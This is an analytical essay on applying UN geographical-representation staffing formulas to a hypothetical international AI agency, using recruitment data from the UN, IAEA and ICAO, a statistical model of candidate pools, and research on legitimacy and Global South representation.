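Suppose an AI agency includes all 193 UN members, has 300 geographical posts and uses the UN's current scale of assessments. It would distribute 120 posts by membership, 165 by contributions and 15 by population. India has about 17.8 per cent of the world's people, China 17.4, the United States 4.2 and the United Kingdom 0.85. The last row of the table is for a very small state that pays the minimum contribution, 0.001 per cent of the budget. Twenty-eight states pay that rate, though some have larger populations.

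| State | Membership | Contribution | Population | Midpoint | Range at 15% | Midpoint with membership at 55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.62 | 36.30 | 0.63 | 37.6 | 32–43 | 27.9 |
| China | 0.62 | 33.01 | 2.61 | 36.2 | 31–42 | 27.5 |
| United Kingdom | 0.62 | 6.59 | 0.13 | 7.3 | 6–8 | 5.8 |
| India | 0.62 | 1.82 | 2.67 | 5.1 | 4–6 | 4.9 |
| Very small minimum contributor | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.9 |

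The United States and China together have a midpoint of almost 74 posts, a quarter of the agency. Their budget contributions account for all but about four and a half of those posts. This weakens the case for the UN formula as an egalitarian alternative to hiring on merit, since an equal division of posts would give each of the two countries 1.6.

The UN scale of assessments gives a discount to countries with below-average income per head and caps the rate for the least developed countries at 0.01 per cent. These rules lower poor countries' bills, but they also reduce those countries' share of posts, because the staffing formula gives more posts to countries that pay more. The effect is visible in India's row, where the midpoint is about a seventh of China's even though India has more people. The 54 African states together pay 1.088 per cent of the budget, slightly less than India alone,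 and their contributions would earn them fewer than two posts in total at the AI agency.

Contributions are also capped at 22 per cent of the budget. The United States already pays that share, so the formula cannot give it more posts for its economic weight however fast its economy grows. China is still below the cap, but another rise like the one in the last three-year scale would take it there. Because its population is larger, it would then have a higher midpoint than the United States.

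These calculations assume that both the United States and China join. If the United States stayed out and the other members divided its share of the budget in proportion to their own, China's midpoint would rise to about 46 posts, 15 per cent of the agency. Japan's would be the next highest, at about 15 posts. Governments that had joined partly to avoid domination by the two AI powers might find this result harder to accept than the one with both countries as members.

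The last column repeats the calculation with membership weighted at 55 per cent and contributions at 40. The two largest states lose 18 posts between them and fall to 18 per cent of the agency. India loses a little too, because it pays more than an equal share of the budget. The very small state rises from 0.6 to 0.9 of a post, which is still less than one. In the UN Secretariat, the same change would bring such a state about four extra people.

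### Other agencies' weights

The Food and Agriculture Organization adopted the UN's own weights in 2003, but in the same year the World Health Assembly set the World Health Organization's at 45 per cent for membership, 45 for contributions and 10 for population. The World Intellectual Property Organization sets ranges for whole regions, and people familiar with its rule usually describe the split as about a quarter for membership and three quarters for contributions. The IAEA's regional test is based only on budget contributions.

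Applied to the same 300 posts and the UN's scale of assessments, the rules give very different midpoints.

| Weights (membership / contribution / population) | United States | China | India | Very small minimum contributor | 54 African states together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 100 / 0 (the UN before 1962; the IAEA, by region) | 66.0 | 60.0 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 3.3 |
| 25 / 75 / 0 (WIPO, approximately) | 49.9 | 45.4 | 2.9 | 0.4 | 23.4 |
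| 40 / 55 / 5 (UN, FAO) | 37.6 | 36.2 | 5.1 | 0.6 | 38.2 |
| 45 / 45 / 10 (WHO) | 31.7 | 32.9 | 7.5 | 0.7 | 44.8 |
| 55 / 40 / 5 (option in the 2018 assessment) | 27.9 | 27.5 | 4.9 | 0.9 | 50.3 |

Africa could expect anything from 3 posts to 50, depending on the weights. Most of that difference comes from the membership factor, because Africa has more than a quarter of the UN's member states. India, as a single state, gains little from membership and does best under the WHO's weights because they double the value of population. Developing countries therefore have different interests in this negotiation. An African delegation should ask for a high membership weight and an Indian one for a high population weight, and a compromise that satisfies one may leave the other worse off.

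If an AI agency used only the contribution test, it could employ four Africans among 300 professionals and report that Africa had more than its share of posts. An agency that adopts the IAEA's method would therefore also need something like the IAEA General Conference's separate request for more staff from developing countries.

### Why the ranges fail in a small agency

The UN's method assumes that a member state's equal share is worth several posts. If 40 per cent of the base is divided equally among 193 members, each member's share reaches one whole post only when the base is at least 483 posts, and two only when it is at least 965. An agency with 300 posts is well below both thresholds.

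The first problem is the minimum width, which the UN calculates by subtracting two posts from a state's membership share. In the AI agency that gives 0.62 − 2, or about −1.4, which is meaningless. If the drafters instead copied the Secretariat's present figure of 8.6 posts each way, every state with a midpoint below 8.6 would have a lower limit below zero, and only the United States, China, Japan and Germany could be underrepresented. The agency would still call a state with no nationals on its staff unrepresented, but a single appointment would bring any country outside those four within its range, including India and the United Kingdom.

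Dropping the minimum and relying on 15 per cent does not help either. The range for a very small state such as Fiji would then be 0.53 to 0.72 of a person. The UN rounds limits to the nearest whole number, so both would become one. The state would be underrepresented with no nationals on staff, adequately represented with one and overrepresented with two.

A bigger problem with rounding is that the lower limits add up to more posts than the agency has. About 140 of the 193 states have midpoints below one post, and each of their lower limits rounds to one. Adding these to the lower limits of the larger states gives a total of about 312 posts, but the agency has only 300. Even if it filled every post and allocated each one perfectly, some states would remain below their ranges, and the head of the agency would have to report a failure that recruiters could not have prevented.

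Regional ranges avoid the problem of fractions. Under the UN's weights, Africa as a whole has a midpoint of 38 posts and a range of about 32 to 44, which is wide enough to absorb a few resignations and narrow enough to be a meaningful constraint. But the agency could fill all of those posts with people from Nigeria, Kenya, Egypt and South Africa and still report no shortfall. Whether a country with no posts of its own would be satisfied that its neighbours have some is a political question, though the IAEA manages with many members in that position.

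A smaller membership would also help. WAICO has 29 founding signatories. In a body of that size with 300 geographical posts, the membership factor alone would give each state about four posts, and the UN's method for the minimum would produce a sensible figure of about two posts each way. The formula would therefore work, but the body would leave out most of the world's countries.

### Setting the ranges beside the pool of experts

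The UN formula gives the United States and China, the two leading AI states, a quarter of all posts. This is more than they would get if posts were divided equally among countries, but much less than their share of NeurIPS authors. In the Carnegie data for 2025, the two countries account for about 75 per cent of these authors by workplace and 71 per cent by first degree.

Suppose that the agency has a technical core of 100 of its 300 posts and fills it in proportion to the same data. On the workplace count, the core would have 34 Americans and 41 Chinese, within the upper limits of 43 and 42. The agency could then hire only nine more Americans and one more Chinese for the other 200 posts, which include its lawyers, trainers and administrators. On the first-degree count, the core would have 57 Chinese, so China would be overrepresented before the agency filled any other posts. On either count,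 the formula would restrict Chinese recruitment most.

Since a desirable range is only a guide, the agency could still hire the people it needed. But once China exceeded its range, the agency would have to defend each further Chinese appointment to the other members, even for posts that dozens of countries could fill. That may be acceptable, because a range that leaves room for scarce specialists and pushes the agency to recruit elsewhere for other posts does roughly what Article 101 requires. It would become a problem if the technical core grew, because hires for the core alone would exceed the range.

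Some governments may propose to solve this by adding expertise to the formula. The troop factor is a partial precedent, since it would have rewarded states for something other than money. If the AI agency took the same 27.5 percentage points from the contribution factor and distributed them according to the share of NeurIPS authors working in each country, the US midpoint would rise to about 47 posts and China's to about 54, together a third of the agency's posts. If it instead counted authors by where they earned their first degrees, the US midpoint would be 30 and China's 67. The choice of dataset would move the US midpoint by 17 posts, more than twice the United Kingdom's midpoint under the ordinary formula, so every government would have a reason to dispute how researchers are counted. The UN's three factors are crude, but a state cannot raise its membership share by publishing more papers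 and can raise its contribution share only by paying more.

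## What distribution rules have done to recruitment and competence

The UN Secretariat, the IAEA and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets standards for air travel, have recruited under geographical rules for decades. By their own measures, the Secretariat and ICAO employ too few Americans, Chinese and Japanese, and the IAEA too few people from North America and the Far East. Preference for underrepresented countries has therefore, at least on paper, favoured the United States and China, the two leading AI states, despite a common fear that such rules shut out candidates from the countries with the most expertise.

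### Which nationals are missing

At the end of 2024, 17 of the UN's 193 member states were unrepresented, 31 were underrepresented, 123 were within range and 22 were above it. The United Nations staffing report for that year puts the total shortfall at 654 people. China needed 258 more nationals to reach its lower limit, Japan 122 and the United States 113, together three quarters of the shortfall. Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Qatar and Kuwait needed 69 between them. The remaining 41 states were short by 92 people, most of them by one or two.

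By headcount, the UN is mainly short of nationals of rich or very large states. One possible reason is that skilled people in those states have better-paid work at home, though the staffing figures are not evidence for or against this. If it is true, pay would matter even more in recruiting frontier AI staff.

ICAO gives each state a single desirable level instead of a range. According to ICAO (2025), nationals of 86 of its 193 member states held geographical posts at the end of 2024. The United States had 8 people against a desirable level of 35, China 7 against 22, and Japan 6 against 11.

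ICAO could not have satisfied every state even with perfect recruitment. It has 284 geographical posts, but the states' levels add up to 333 because each is at least one. The hypothetical AI agency with 300 posts had the same problem. ICAO also sets regional levels, which add up to 284 but don't show gaps within a region. Africa had 47 people against a regional level of 42, so it counted as overrepresented, although 32 of its 54 states had nobody and nine of the 47 people were Kenyans. North America was also above its level, because 46 Canadians more than made up for the shortage of Americans.

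Canada, which hosts ICAO's headquarters in Montreal, has a desirable level of four there. Other host countries are also heavily represented in the organisations they host. Kenya, where the UN has a large office, had 88 nationals in geographical posts in October 2024, when the top of its range was 22. At the IAEA in Vienna, Austria had 62 regular professional staff in June 2025, more than China (39) or Germany (29). People who already live near an organisation find it easier to take a job there, and some join through a spouse's posting or a first job as a student. An AI agency's choice of city could therefore affect its mix of nationalities as much as its choice of formula.

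The IAEA's share of professional staff from developing countries rose from 32.4 per cent in 2023 to 34.9 per cent in 2025, but more than half of the increase came from having fewer staff from other countries. The number of staff from developing countries rose by only 11, from 386 to 397, while the total fell from 1,190 to 1,136. Had the total stayed the same, the share would have reached 33.4 per cent.

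### Fewer countries below range, more people missing

The number of states below their range at the UN fell from 60 to 48 during 2024. However, the individual shortfalls in the UN's report add up to 654 people at the end of that year, up 42 per cent from 459 a year earlier.

Both changes follow largely from the 2024 reform, which raised the lower limits of the largest contributors and reduced those of the smallest states. Seventeen underrepresented states came within range that year, and 13 of them had needed only one more national on staff to do so. The lower limit for the smallest of these fell enough to bring them within range without any appointments.

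One person can also change a small state's status. In 2024 Angola and Belize stopped being unrepresented when the UN recruited one national of each. Andorra did so because the enlarged base included a post an Andorran already held, and Brunei and Guinea-Bissau because a national of each moved from an uncounted post to a counted one. Papua New Guinea became unrepresented when its only national in a geographical post left. Counting states gives each of these changes as much weight as the arrival of a hundred Chinese staff would have.

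By the end of 2025 representation had changed only a little. UN-Habitat (2026), the UN's programme for cities, reports that 65 per cent of states were within range, 12 per cent above it, 13 per cent underrepresented and 10 per cent unrepresented. The Group of 77 (2026) counted 25 underrepresented and 19 unrepresented states in November, two more unrepresented than at the end of 2024.

Budget cuts may make the next figures hard to interpret. The UN's budget for 2026 largely follows a proposal to cut almost 19 per cent of staff posts, according to IISD's *UN's USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts*. If geographical posts fell in proportion, the American lower limit would drop from 543 to about 440. The UN had 435 Americans in those posts in October 2024, so the United States could come almost within range without any recruitment if few Americans left in the cuts.

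### The 50 per cent pledge

According to *Geographical diversity*, a May 2023 page of the UN's staff selection manual, heads of UN departments have promised the Secretary-General to fill at least half of their geographical vacancies with people from unrepresented or underrepresented states. This target is usually compared with the share of outside recruits from those states, which has stayed close to one third.

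| Year | Outside recruits to geographical posts | From unrepresented or underrepresented states | Share | Departures of staff from underrepresented states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 63 | 24 | 38% | 15 |
| 2021 | 108 | 39 | 36% | 32 |
| 2022 | 176 | 63 | 36% | 26 |
| 2023 | 128 | 43 | 34% | 32 |
| 2024 | 104 | 35 | 34% | 55 |
| Total | 579 | 204 | 35% | 160 |

The last column shows why a third has not been enough. Over five years, the UN recruited 204 people from states below their range and lost 160, a net gain of 44. In 2024 it lost more than it recruited. The two columns do not cover exactly the same countries, because a state's status can change between a person's arrival and departure, and both leave out transfers within the UN. But they indicate roughly how slowly outside recruitment closes a gap of several hundred.

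But the pledge covers all geographical vacancies, and the UN fills many of these with existing staff. Between 2020 and 2024, 310 of its 1,399 selections for geographical posts, or 22 per cent, went to candidates from unrepresented or underrepresented states. By this measure, departments achieved less than half of what they had promised.

Departments could not have kept the promise through their final choices alone. Half of 1,399 is about 700, but the lists of endorsed candidates from which they choose contained only 627 people from those states. Selecting all 627 would have brought the share to 45 per cent, and even that was impossible where two of them had applied for the same post. To reach half, the UN needed more good applicants from those states or different decisions earlier in the process.

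Nobody outside the UN can tell which departments came closest. The General Assembly had asked for information on senior managers' progress towards their geographical targets, but its advisory committee complained in February 2025 that the Secretary-General's report left this out (United Nations, 2025). The committee made the same complaint a year later, according to UN Transcripts' *Fifth Committee, 22nd plenary meeting* (2026). The Group of 77 supports including the 50 per cent target in future reports.

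The Assembly has also encouraged the Secretary-General to work towards bringing every state within range by 2030. Allowing for retirements, the UN estimates that it would need to recruit 779 people from the right countries by the end of 2029, or about 156 a year. In 2024 it recruited only 104 people from outside the organisation for all geographical posts, partly because a cash shortage had led it to restrict recruitment. At the end of that year, 906 of its 5,127 geographical posts were vacant. This was more than the whole national shortfall, but departments could not freely fill the vacancies.

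### Where the preference enters the selection process

The UN received 231,951 applications for geographical vacancies between 2020 and 2024, about 175 for each vacancy. The average vacancy drew 68 applications from overrepresented states, 77 from states within range, 29 from underrepresented states and fewer than one from an unrepresented state. The table shows how applicants progressed through the process. Each percentage after the first row is the share of candidates who remained from the previous stage, except in the last row, which gives the share of all applicants whom the UN selected.

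| Stage | Unrepresented | Underrepresented | Within range | Overrepresented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 868 | 38,576 | 102,780 | 89,727 |
| Screening | 57% | 68% | 67% | 67% |
| Assessment | 36% | 33% | 31% | 34% |
| Endorsement | 5.6% | 7.1% | 5.6% | 6.4% |
| Selection | 40% | 50% | 46% | 41% |
| Selected, of all applicants | 0.5% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.6% |

An applicant from an underrepresented state was about 1.3 times as likely to get the job as one from an overrepresented state. None of this advantage arose at screening or assessment. About two thirds arose at final selection, where departments chose 50 per cent of endorsed candidates from underrepresented states and 41 per cent of those from overrepresented ones. The rest arose at endorsement, and the figures cannot show whether that part reflects a preference for underrepresented states or better candidates from them.

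Geography may have changed only around 53 appointments in five years, or 4 per cent of the total. Departments selected 306 endorsed candidates from underrepresented states, and would have selected about 253 at the lower rate of 41 per cent. The UN had already found all the endorsed candidates suitable, which fits the reading of Article 101 that treats "highest standards" as a threshold. Departments had an average of about 2.2 endorsed candidates for each selection, so they were often choosing between two people.

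For unrepresented states, selection matters less than the number of applications. They sent 0.4 per cent of all applications, and four of their 868 applicants succeeded. At that rate, the 17 states that had nobody at the end of 2024 would have to send more than 13,000 applications to reach their lower limits, about fifteen times as many as all unrepresented states sent in five years. Many have populations too small to send that many. Their applicants also passed screening less often (57 per cent, compared with 67 or 68 per cent for the other groups), so a general appeal for more applications would bring in many people who do not meet the formal requirements.

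The IAEA has a similar record. In the two years to June 2025, it received 8,157 applications from unrepresented and underrepresented states, up from 5,801 in the previous period. The number of these applicants it recommended rose from 109 to 131, which was a smaller proportion of the total. But it offered jobs to 41.2 per cent of those it recommended, up from 21.1 per cent, so offers rose from about 23 to about 54. Most of that increase came from the higher offer rate.

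Developing countries as a group do not seem to have a similar advantage at the IAEA. They accounted for 53.8 per cent of applications for professional vacancies but 46.3 per cent of new appointments to regular posts. If the two figures cover roughly the same vacancies, applications from developing countries succeeded about three quarters as often as those from elsewhere. Of the 122 developing member states, 118 sent at least one application, but 44 of them sent about 90 per cent of the group's applications.

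At ICAO, the figures show no preference for candidates from unrepresented and underrepresented states. They made up an average of 30 per cent of applicants and 30 per cent of outside appointees to geographical posts between 2022 and 2024. The numbers are very small, though. In 2024 only nine outside candidates were appointed to such posts, three of them from those states.

Organisations can also bring in specialists without using counted posts. ICAO had 270 consultants, seconded staff and other non-staff personnel at the end of 2024, up from 241 two years earlier, and 70 of them worked for it free of charge. It attributes the increase to a tight budget and a need for specialised skills. The IAEA had 280 consultants in June 2025. An AI agency short of model testers would probably do the same, and a staffing rule that covered only established posts would leave out some of the people doing the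 most technical work.

### What a smaller pool costs

The UN's preference changes few appointments, so it says little about what a stricter rule would cost. A simple model can give an idea. Suppose that the skill of candidates follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Its standard deviation measures how much candidates differ, and about two thirds of them lie within one standard deviation of the average. If *n* people apply and the recruiter can identify the best one, that person's expected skill is

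E(best of *n*) = *n* ∫ *x* φ(*x*) Φ(*x*)ⁿ⁻¹ d*x*

Here *x* is skill in standard deviations above the average, φ(*x*) is the height of the bell curve at *x*, and Φ(*x*) is the proportion of people below *x*. The term Φ(*x*)ⁿ⁻¹ is the chance that all the other candidates are less skilled than someone at *x*. The integral has no simple solution for large *n*, but a computer can evaluate it easily.

| Candidates | Best candidate | Average of the ten best | Chance that someone reaches 1.5 | Chance that someone reaches 2.5 |
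|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.7 | over 99% | 46% |
| 30 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 87% | 17% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 0 | 50% | 6% |

A pool of 30 is realistic for AI. Judging by the Carnegie data on conference authors, excluding Americans and Chinese from a post would leave about 25 to 29 of every 100 candidates. The best of them would be about half a standard deviation below the best of the hundred. Reserving a post for one country would widen this gap. About four of every 100 authors took their first degree in India, and the best of four candidates is expected to be only 1.0 standard deviation above the average, compared with 2.5 for the best of the full pool.

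The loss grows when the agency has to fill several posts from the same pool. The best ten of 100 candidates would average 1.7, but if a quota reserved ten posts for a group with only ten candidates, the agency would have to take all of them, and their average would be zero. Reserving one post for each of ten large regions would do less damage than reserving ten posts for one small group.

All this assumes that the pools have the same average skill, and they may not. The best of ten candidates whose average is one standard deviation higher would be at 2.5, as good as the best of the hundred. This could happen if only the strongest people in a country applied. But if the average in a pool of 30 were half a standard deviation lower, its best candidate would be at about 1.5, a full standard deviation behind. UN applicants from underrepresented states did about as well as the others at screening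 and assessment, so there is no sign that they were less able on average. This is weak evidence, because those states included China, Japan and the United States, and most of the posts were less technical than model testing.

For some posts, the best candidate is hardly more useful than a good one. Training officials to use standard tests may be work of this kind. If a job requires a skill of 1.5 and extra ability adds nothing, a pool of 30 will contain someone suitable 87 per cent of the time, so the geographical preference will usually do no harm. The best candidate probably matters more when the job is to find unexpected ways around a frontier model's safeguards, because one very able tester may discover something that several competent ones miss. If that job requires a skill of 2.5, cutting the pool from 100 to 30 reduces the chance that it contains someone suitable from 46 to 17 per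 cent.

Recruiters cannot measure skill perfectly, so a smaller pool lowers the expected performance of hires less than it otherwise would. If the correlation between assessment scores and later performance is 0.5, the best scorer among 100 candidates is expected to perform 1.25 standard deviations above average, and the best among 30 about 1.0. The difference is about 0.25 standard deviations, compared with about 0.5 if assessments predicted performance perfectly. An agency that uses good practical tests would therefore lose more by restricting its pool than one with poor interviews, which gains little from a large pool.

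### Reserving posts and meeting an overall target

A target for the whole organisation lowers the quality of hires less than a quota on particular posts does. The UN receives 175 applicants per vacancy. If 30 of them came from countries below their range, the best of the 175 would be 2.7 standard deviations above the average applicant and the best of the 30 would be 2.0 above it. Reserving a post for those countries would therefore lower the quality of the hire by about 0.65 standard deviations. If the UN reserved every second post without looking at who had applied, the average loss over all posts would be about 0.33 standard deviations.

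If the agency must still give half its posts to those countries but can decide which half after assessing the candidates, the average loss falls by two-thirds, to roughly 0.1. For about 17 per cent of posts, the best applicant comes from one of them anyway. The agency can fill the rest of the half by choosing the posts where the best applicant from those countries is closest to the best overall. This requires comparable scores for different jobs, which few organisations have, and the freedom to wait before deciding. An agency that needs a particular expert at once cannot wait to compare that post with later ones.

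The number of applicants matters too. If only ten qualified people apply for a specialist post and two come from countries below their range, choosing the better of those two instead of the best of all ten lowers the expected quality of the hire by almost a full standard deviation. The preferred group's share of applicants is about the same as in the UN example, but the loss is one and a half times as large. A preference that does little harm in recruiting economists, with 175 applicants per post, could do serious harm in recruiting frontier model testers.

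In a new AI agency, however, the preferred countries would at first include the United States and China, because no country would have any nationals on the staff and all would be below their ranges. Under the UN formula, in an agency with 300 posts, Americans would remain a preferred group until there were 32 of them, and Chinese until there were 31. Until then, these two countries alone would provide about three quarters of the qualified candidates, and the best of 75 people is only 0.1 standard deviations worse than the best of 100. Once both had reached their limits, the preferred group would shrink to the remaining quarter, and the best of 25 people is about 0.5 standard deviations worse than the best of 100. How much the rule reduced competence would therefore depend on the order in which the agency filled its posts.

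### What the evidence on competence can and cannot settle

Staffing data show that the UN and the IAEA have applied geographical preference largely among candidates who had already passed an assessment, so neither organisation seems to have been appointing people who failed it. They may still have chosen the weaker of two suitable candidates. In the model, the second-best of 100 candidates is expected to be about 0.36 standard deviations below the best, and the difference in performance would be smaller because assessment is imperfect.

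Testing whether distribution rules led to worse work requires comparing the people who got a post because of their nationality with the people who would otherwise have got it. Recruitment figures do not measure how well staff performed. Comparing the average performance of staff from underrepresented and overrepresented countries would not isolate the effect of the rules either, because most staff from underrepresented countries would have been appointed without any preference.

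In the UN, that means about 53 people in five years. Even if a researcher could identify them and had reliable performance scores for everyone, comparing them with the other 1,346 would reliably detect only a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. The loss predicted by the model is smaller, so a study could find no difference even if the preference had lowered performance. Reliable scores are also lacking. In February 2026 the advisory committee called for better collection of data on staff performance, more analysis of underperformance and standards specific to each function.

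The IAEA would be a closer comparison for an AI agency, since some of its staff inspect nuclear sites and it recruits specialists in fields where candidates are hard to find. But its published figures on applications and appointments combine inspectors with lawyers, budget officers and other professionals, so they would not show whether a preference that worked well in the budget office had failed in the inspectorate. Direct evidence for frontier AI does not exist yet, because no international agency has employed core technical staff whose work could be studied.

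Applying the UN's experience to that core is risky because each post could attract far fewer than 175 applicants and because exceptional ability adds more to the work. If each standard deviation of skill multiplied a tester's output by 1.5, the best of 100 applicants would produce about a fifth more than the best of 30, and a larger multiplier would widen the difference. For a post where results depend on rare ability, the UN's mild preference among endorsed candidates might still be acceptable, but reserving the post might not be.

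The model also ranks all candidates on one scale, which leaves out abilities that depend on where a person has lived and worked. An evaluator checking whether an AI model gives dangerous instructions in Hausa or Tamil needs to understand the language, and someone helping a ministry set up a testing laboratory needs to know how that government works. For such posts, the most competent candidate may come from a small national pool, and ranking everyone by general machine-learning skill would select the wrong person.

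## What posts would give the Global South

Knowing Hausa, or how a particular ministry works, can make someone from a developing country the best candidate for a post. But governments of developing countries appeal mainly to democracy and fairness when they ask for posts.

### The case their governments make

In October 2025 the Group of 77 told the Fifth Committee that equitable geographical representation is "indispensable to attain a truly democratic Organization". An Egyptian diplomat speaking for the Group had earlier asked for a workforce "truly representative of all the peoples that the Organization serves" (Ismail 2018, *Wanted a Geographically Diverse and Gender-balanced UN*). In a February 2026 statement, the Group said it wanted both "merit-based" selection and regional diversity for the UN's scientific panel on AI.

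The most quoted evidence on AI comes from *Governing AI for Humanity*, the 2024 final report of the UN's High-level Advisory Body, a group of 39 experts from 33 countries whom the Secretary-General convened in 2023. The body examined seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries were parties to all of them, while 118, mostly in the Global South, were parties to none. The UN warned in a press release, quoted in IISD's *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Makes Proposals to Govern AI for Humanity*, that AI's effects "risk being imposed on most people without their having any say". In *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, credited India and the African Union with an active part in the Paris AI summit but wrote that over 100 countries still had "no meaningful voice".

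The count of 118 partly reflects what the Advisory Body chose to include. The Body left out UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI and two General Assembly resolutions, in which nearly every state could take part. The count also measures membership rather than staffing, so an agency open to all states would end this kind of exclusion even if all its staff came from one country.

The deeper problem, according to Okolo and Raji, is that companies in the United States and China set the standards in practice, and other countries adopt systems built for conditions unlike their own. Some campaigners want something more radical than a place in the existing order. Before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, two civil society coalitions called for "a South-led AI paradigm" (Lean, 2026, *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance*).

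The case for giving posts to people from developing countries rests on four claims: they know local conditions, their presence makes decisions acceptable to governments, the jobs train people who later return home, and the posts give their countries a fair share of influence. Each claim needs its own evidence, and a staffing rule that delivers one of these benefits may not deliver the others.

### What staff may do for their countries

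Public administration researchers distinguish passive from active representation. *Unpacking the Bureaucratic Representation–Legitimacy Relationship in International Organizations* (Badache, 2022) uses Mosher's 1968 definitions. Passive representation is how closely the origins of staff mirror those of the population. Active representation means that staff press for the interests of the people they are presumed to represent.

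Article 100 forbids staff to take instructions from governments, so a Kenyan evaluator cannot speak for Kenya, which raises doubt about what Kenya would gain from the post. One reply is that staff can connect an organisation with a country without taking its side, which Gravier, whose work Badache builds on, calls linkage. For example, an Ethiopian evaluator can tell her colleagues that a safety test covers no Ethiopian language, but she would break Article 100 if she delayed a critical report because a minister in Addis Ababa had phoned.

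This reply works well for the claim about knowledge but less well for the claim about influence, because a government that expects its nationals to advance its interests is hoping for something the Charter prohibits. The Group of 77 does not entirely avoid this problem. Its October 2025 statement also said that the Secretariat "operates in service of Member States, rather than as an independent entity", which is hard to reconcile with staff who answer only to the Secretary-General.

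Passive representation does not reliably lead to active representation, even where the law allows it. Badache describes the results of decades of research on national administrations as mixed. But the composition of a staff can change how people respond to it before the staff act any differently. In the police studies she cites, women were more likely to report sexual assaults where there were more female officers, and black citizens regarded forces with more black officers as more legitimate.

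### Knowledge of local conditions

AI systems often fail in ways that people who know the place notice more easily. *The Limits of Global Inclusion in AI Development* (Chan, Okolo and colleagues, 2021) cites research in which image classifiers recognised bridegrooms from Ethiopia and Pakistan less accurately than American ones. In India, several people may share one device, so a system that treats each device as one person can distort a fairness test. Local knowledge also affects which risks people consider. Okolo and Raji note that the African Union's 2024 AI strategy makes environmental harm, including the threat data centres pose to water supplies, one of its four main risks, while the EU's AI Act sorts systems by level of risk.

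These examples show that the agency would need local knowledge, but it might not need to employ the people who have it. It could pay a laboratory in Nairobi to run the tests. To compare these options, the agency could give the same model to three teams: one with staff from the region, one without, and one with no regional staff but a budget to consult a local laboratory. If the third team found as many real faults as the first, the need for local knowledge would be a stronger argument for funding partnerships than for a quota of posts.

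Recruits may also come from an elite that left long ago. When Chan and colleagues wrote, the head of Google's AI laboratory in Accra was a Senegalese researcher whom Google had recruited from Facebook in California, and the head of Microsoft's new laboratory in Nairobi had come from Microsoft's research centre in India. An agency could likewise fill an African post with someone who had spent twenty years in London. Such a person may still know the languages and the officials, and recruiters can test for that directly. Nationality may satisfy a government that wants its nationals on the staff, but it is poor evidence that a candidate knows how people in Kano use a chatbot.

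There is some evidence that recruiting by geography can reduce the emphasis on expertise. Badache reports a study of the European Commission's recruitment competitions between 1958 and 2015. When new members joined, the Commission held competitions that took geography into account, and these put less weight on specialist knowledge. The study examined what recruiters asked for and did not measure how well the recruits later worked, but it is a warning for an agency whose core technical work depends on specialists.

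### Whether a mixed staff makes decisions more acceptable

Badache interviewed 46 diplomats, human resources experts and Secretariat staff to find out why governments care about the nationality of UN staff. She chose the diplomats to cover every continent and countries with high, medium and low representation. Their reasons were that recruiting from many countries was democratic because it let all members take part, fair because it treated states equitably and made the staff look impartial, and useful because it brought in knowledge and different views. One human resources expert said that an organisation with staff from only five of its 193 members could seem to be under those members' control.

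Diplomats from powerful countries linked a state's share of posts to what it paid, while those from smaller countries linked it to membership. One ambassador accepted that Congo could not have as many posts as Britain but wanted "at least equity".

The interviews explain why diplomats value representation, but they can't show how much it changes a government's behaviour. Diplomats have a motive to present a national interest as a principle. Badache accepts that it is very hard to tell when a state regards an organisation as legitimate for reasons other than the benefits it receives.

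Experiments can measure how a leader's identity affects confidence in an international organization, though so far they have mostly measured this among the public. *Race, Representation, and the Legitimacy of International Organizations* (Steinberg and McDowell, 2024) reports ten such experiments in South Africa, the United States and Kenya. The most informative concerned the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose head, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, has both Nigerian and American citizenship. This let the researchers truthfully tell some respondents that the WTO's new leader was "American", others that she was "a Black American", and others that she was "a Black African". Respondents then rated their confidence in the WTO from 0 to 10. Comparing the first two groups isolates the effect of race, because both believed much the same about her nationality. The experiment on the International Labour Organization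 (ILO) used its leader's Canadian and Togolese citizenship in the same way.

| Experiment | Effect among Black respondents | Effect among white respondents |
|---|---|---|
| WTO, South Africa | +0.6 | close to zero |
| WTO, United States | +0.7 | +0.3 |
| WTO, United States, longer description | +0.8 | not tested |
| ILO, United States | more than +1 | less than half as large |
| Invented organisation, United States (support for funding) | +0.4 | zero |

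Many respondents did not take in what they had read about the leader. Among Black respondents whose beliefs were changed by what they had read, Steinberg and McDowell estimate that confidence in the WTO rose by 1.2 points in South Africa and 3.0 in the United States. In Kenya, where ethnicity matters more than race in politics, all three experiments found a positive effect, though smaller than among Black Americans. The effect was larger for the little-known ILO than for the WTO or the World Health Organization. A new AI agency would also be little known, so the identity of its first head might matter more than the identities of later heads.

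For a staffing rule, the comparison between "Black American" and "Black African" matters most, because a leader's region is closer than her race to what a geographical rule counts. Confidence was almost the same in both groups, even in South Africa, so region added little once people knew the leader's race. This was true even of Americans, for whom "a Black American" was a compatriot. No South African read that a South African ran the WTO, so the experiment did not test what effect a compatriot would have had there.

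Other studies suggest that the effects of diversity vary. Chow, Han and Li (2020), in *Racial Representation and Leadership at International Organizations*, described to respondents a scandal over sexual abuse by UN peacekeepers and varied the race of the UN leader responsible for reform. Respondents judged an East Asian leader more competent and trustworthy than an African or a white one. In Chow and Han's *Descriptive Legitimacy and International Organizations*, Americans trusted a UN panel on US refugee policy more when its members were diverse in race and gender, but the effect depended partly on the panel's conclusions. An AI agency's legitimacy would be tested most when it told a government something unwelcome, such as that a national company's model was unsafe.

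None of these experiments asked governments whether they would obey a decision, and most of them studied leaders rather than ordinary staff. A closer test would give officials in many countries the same report on a dangerous model, randomly vary the nationalities of the team that wrote it, and ask whether they would restrict the model. If the answers did not vary with the team's nationalities, the agency would have little reason to expect mixed teams to make its findings more acceptable.

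### Training people and losing them

Posts could help developing countries by giving their nationals experience they cannot get at home, especially in testing unreleased models. But the agency might take scarce experts away from those countries. Okolo and Raji argue that emigration already weakens AI development in poorer countries, where organisations cannot match the salaries of large technology companies. They are writing about companies and technology hubs, and nobody seems to have measured the effect of UN recruitment on a country's supply of AI experts.

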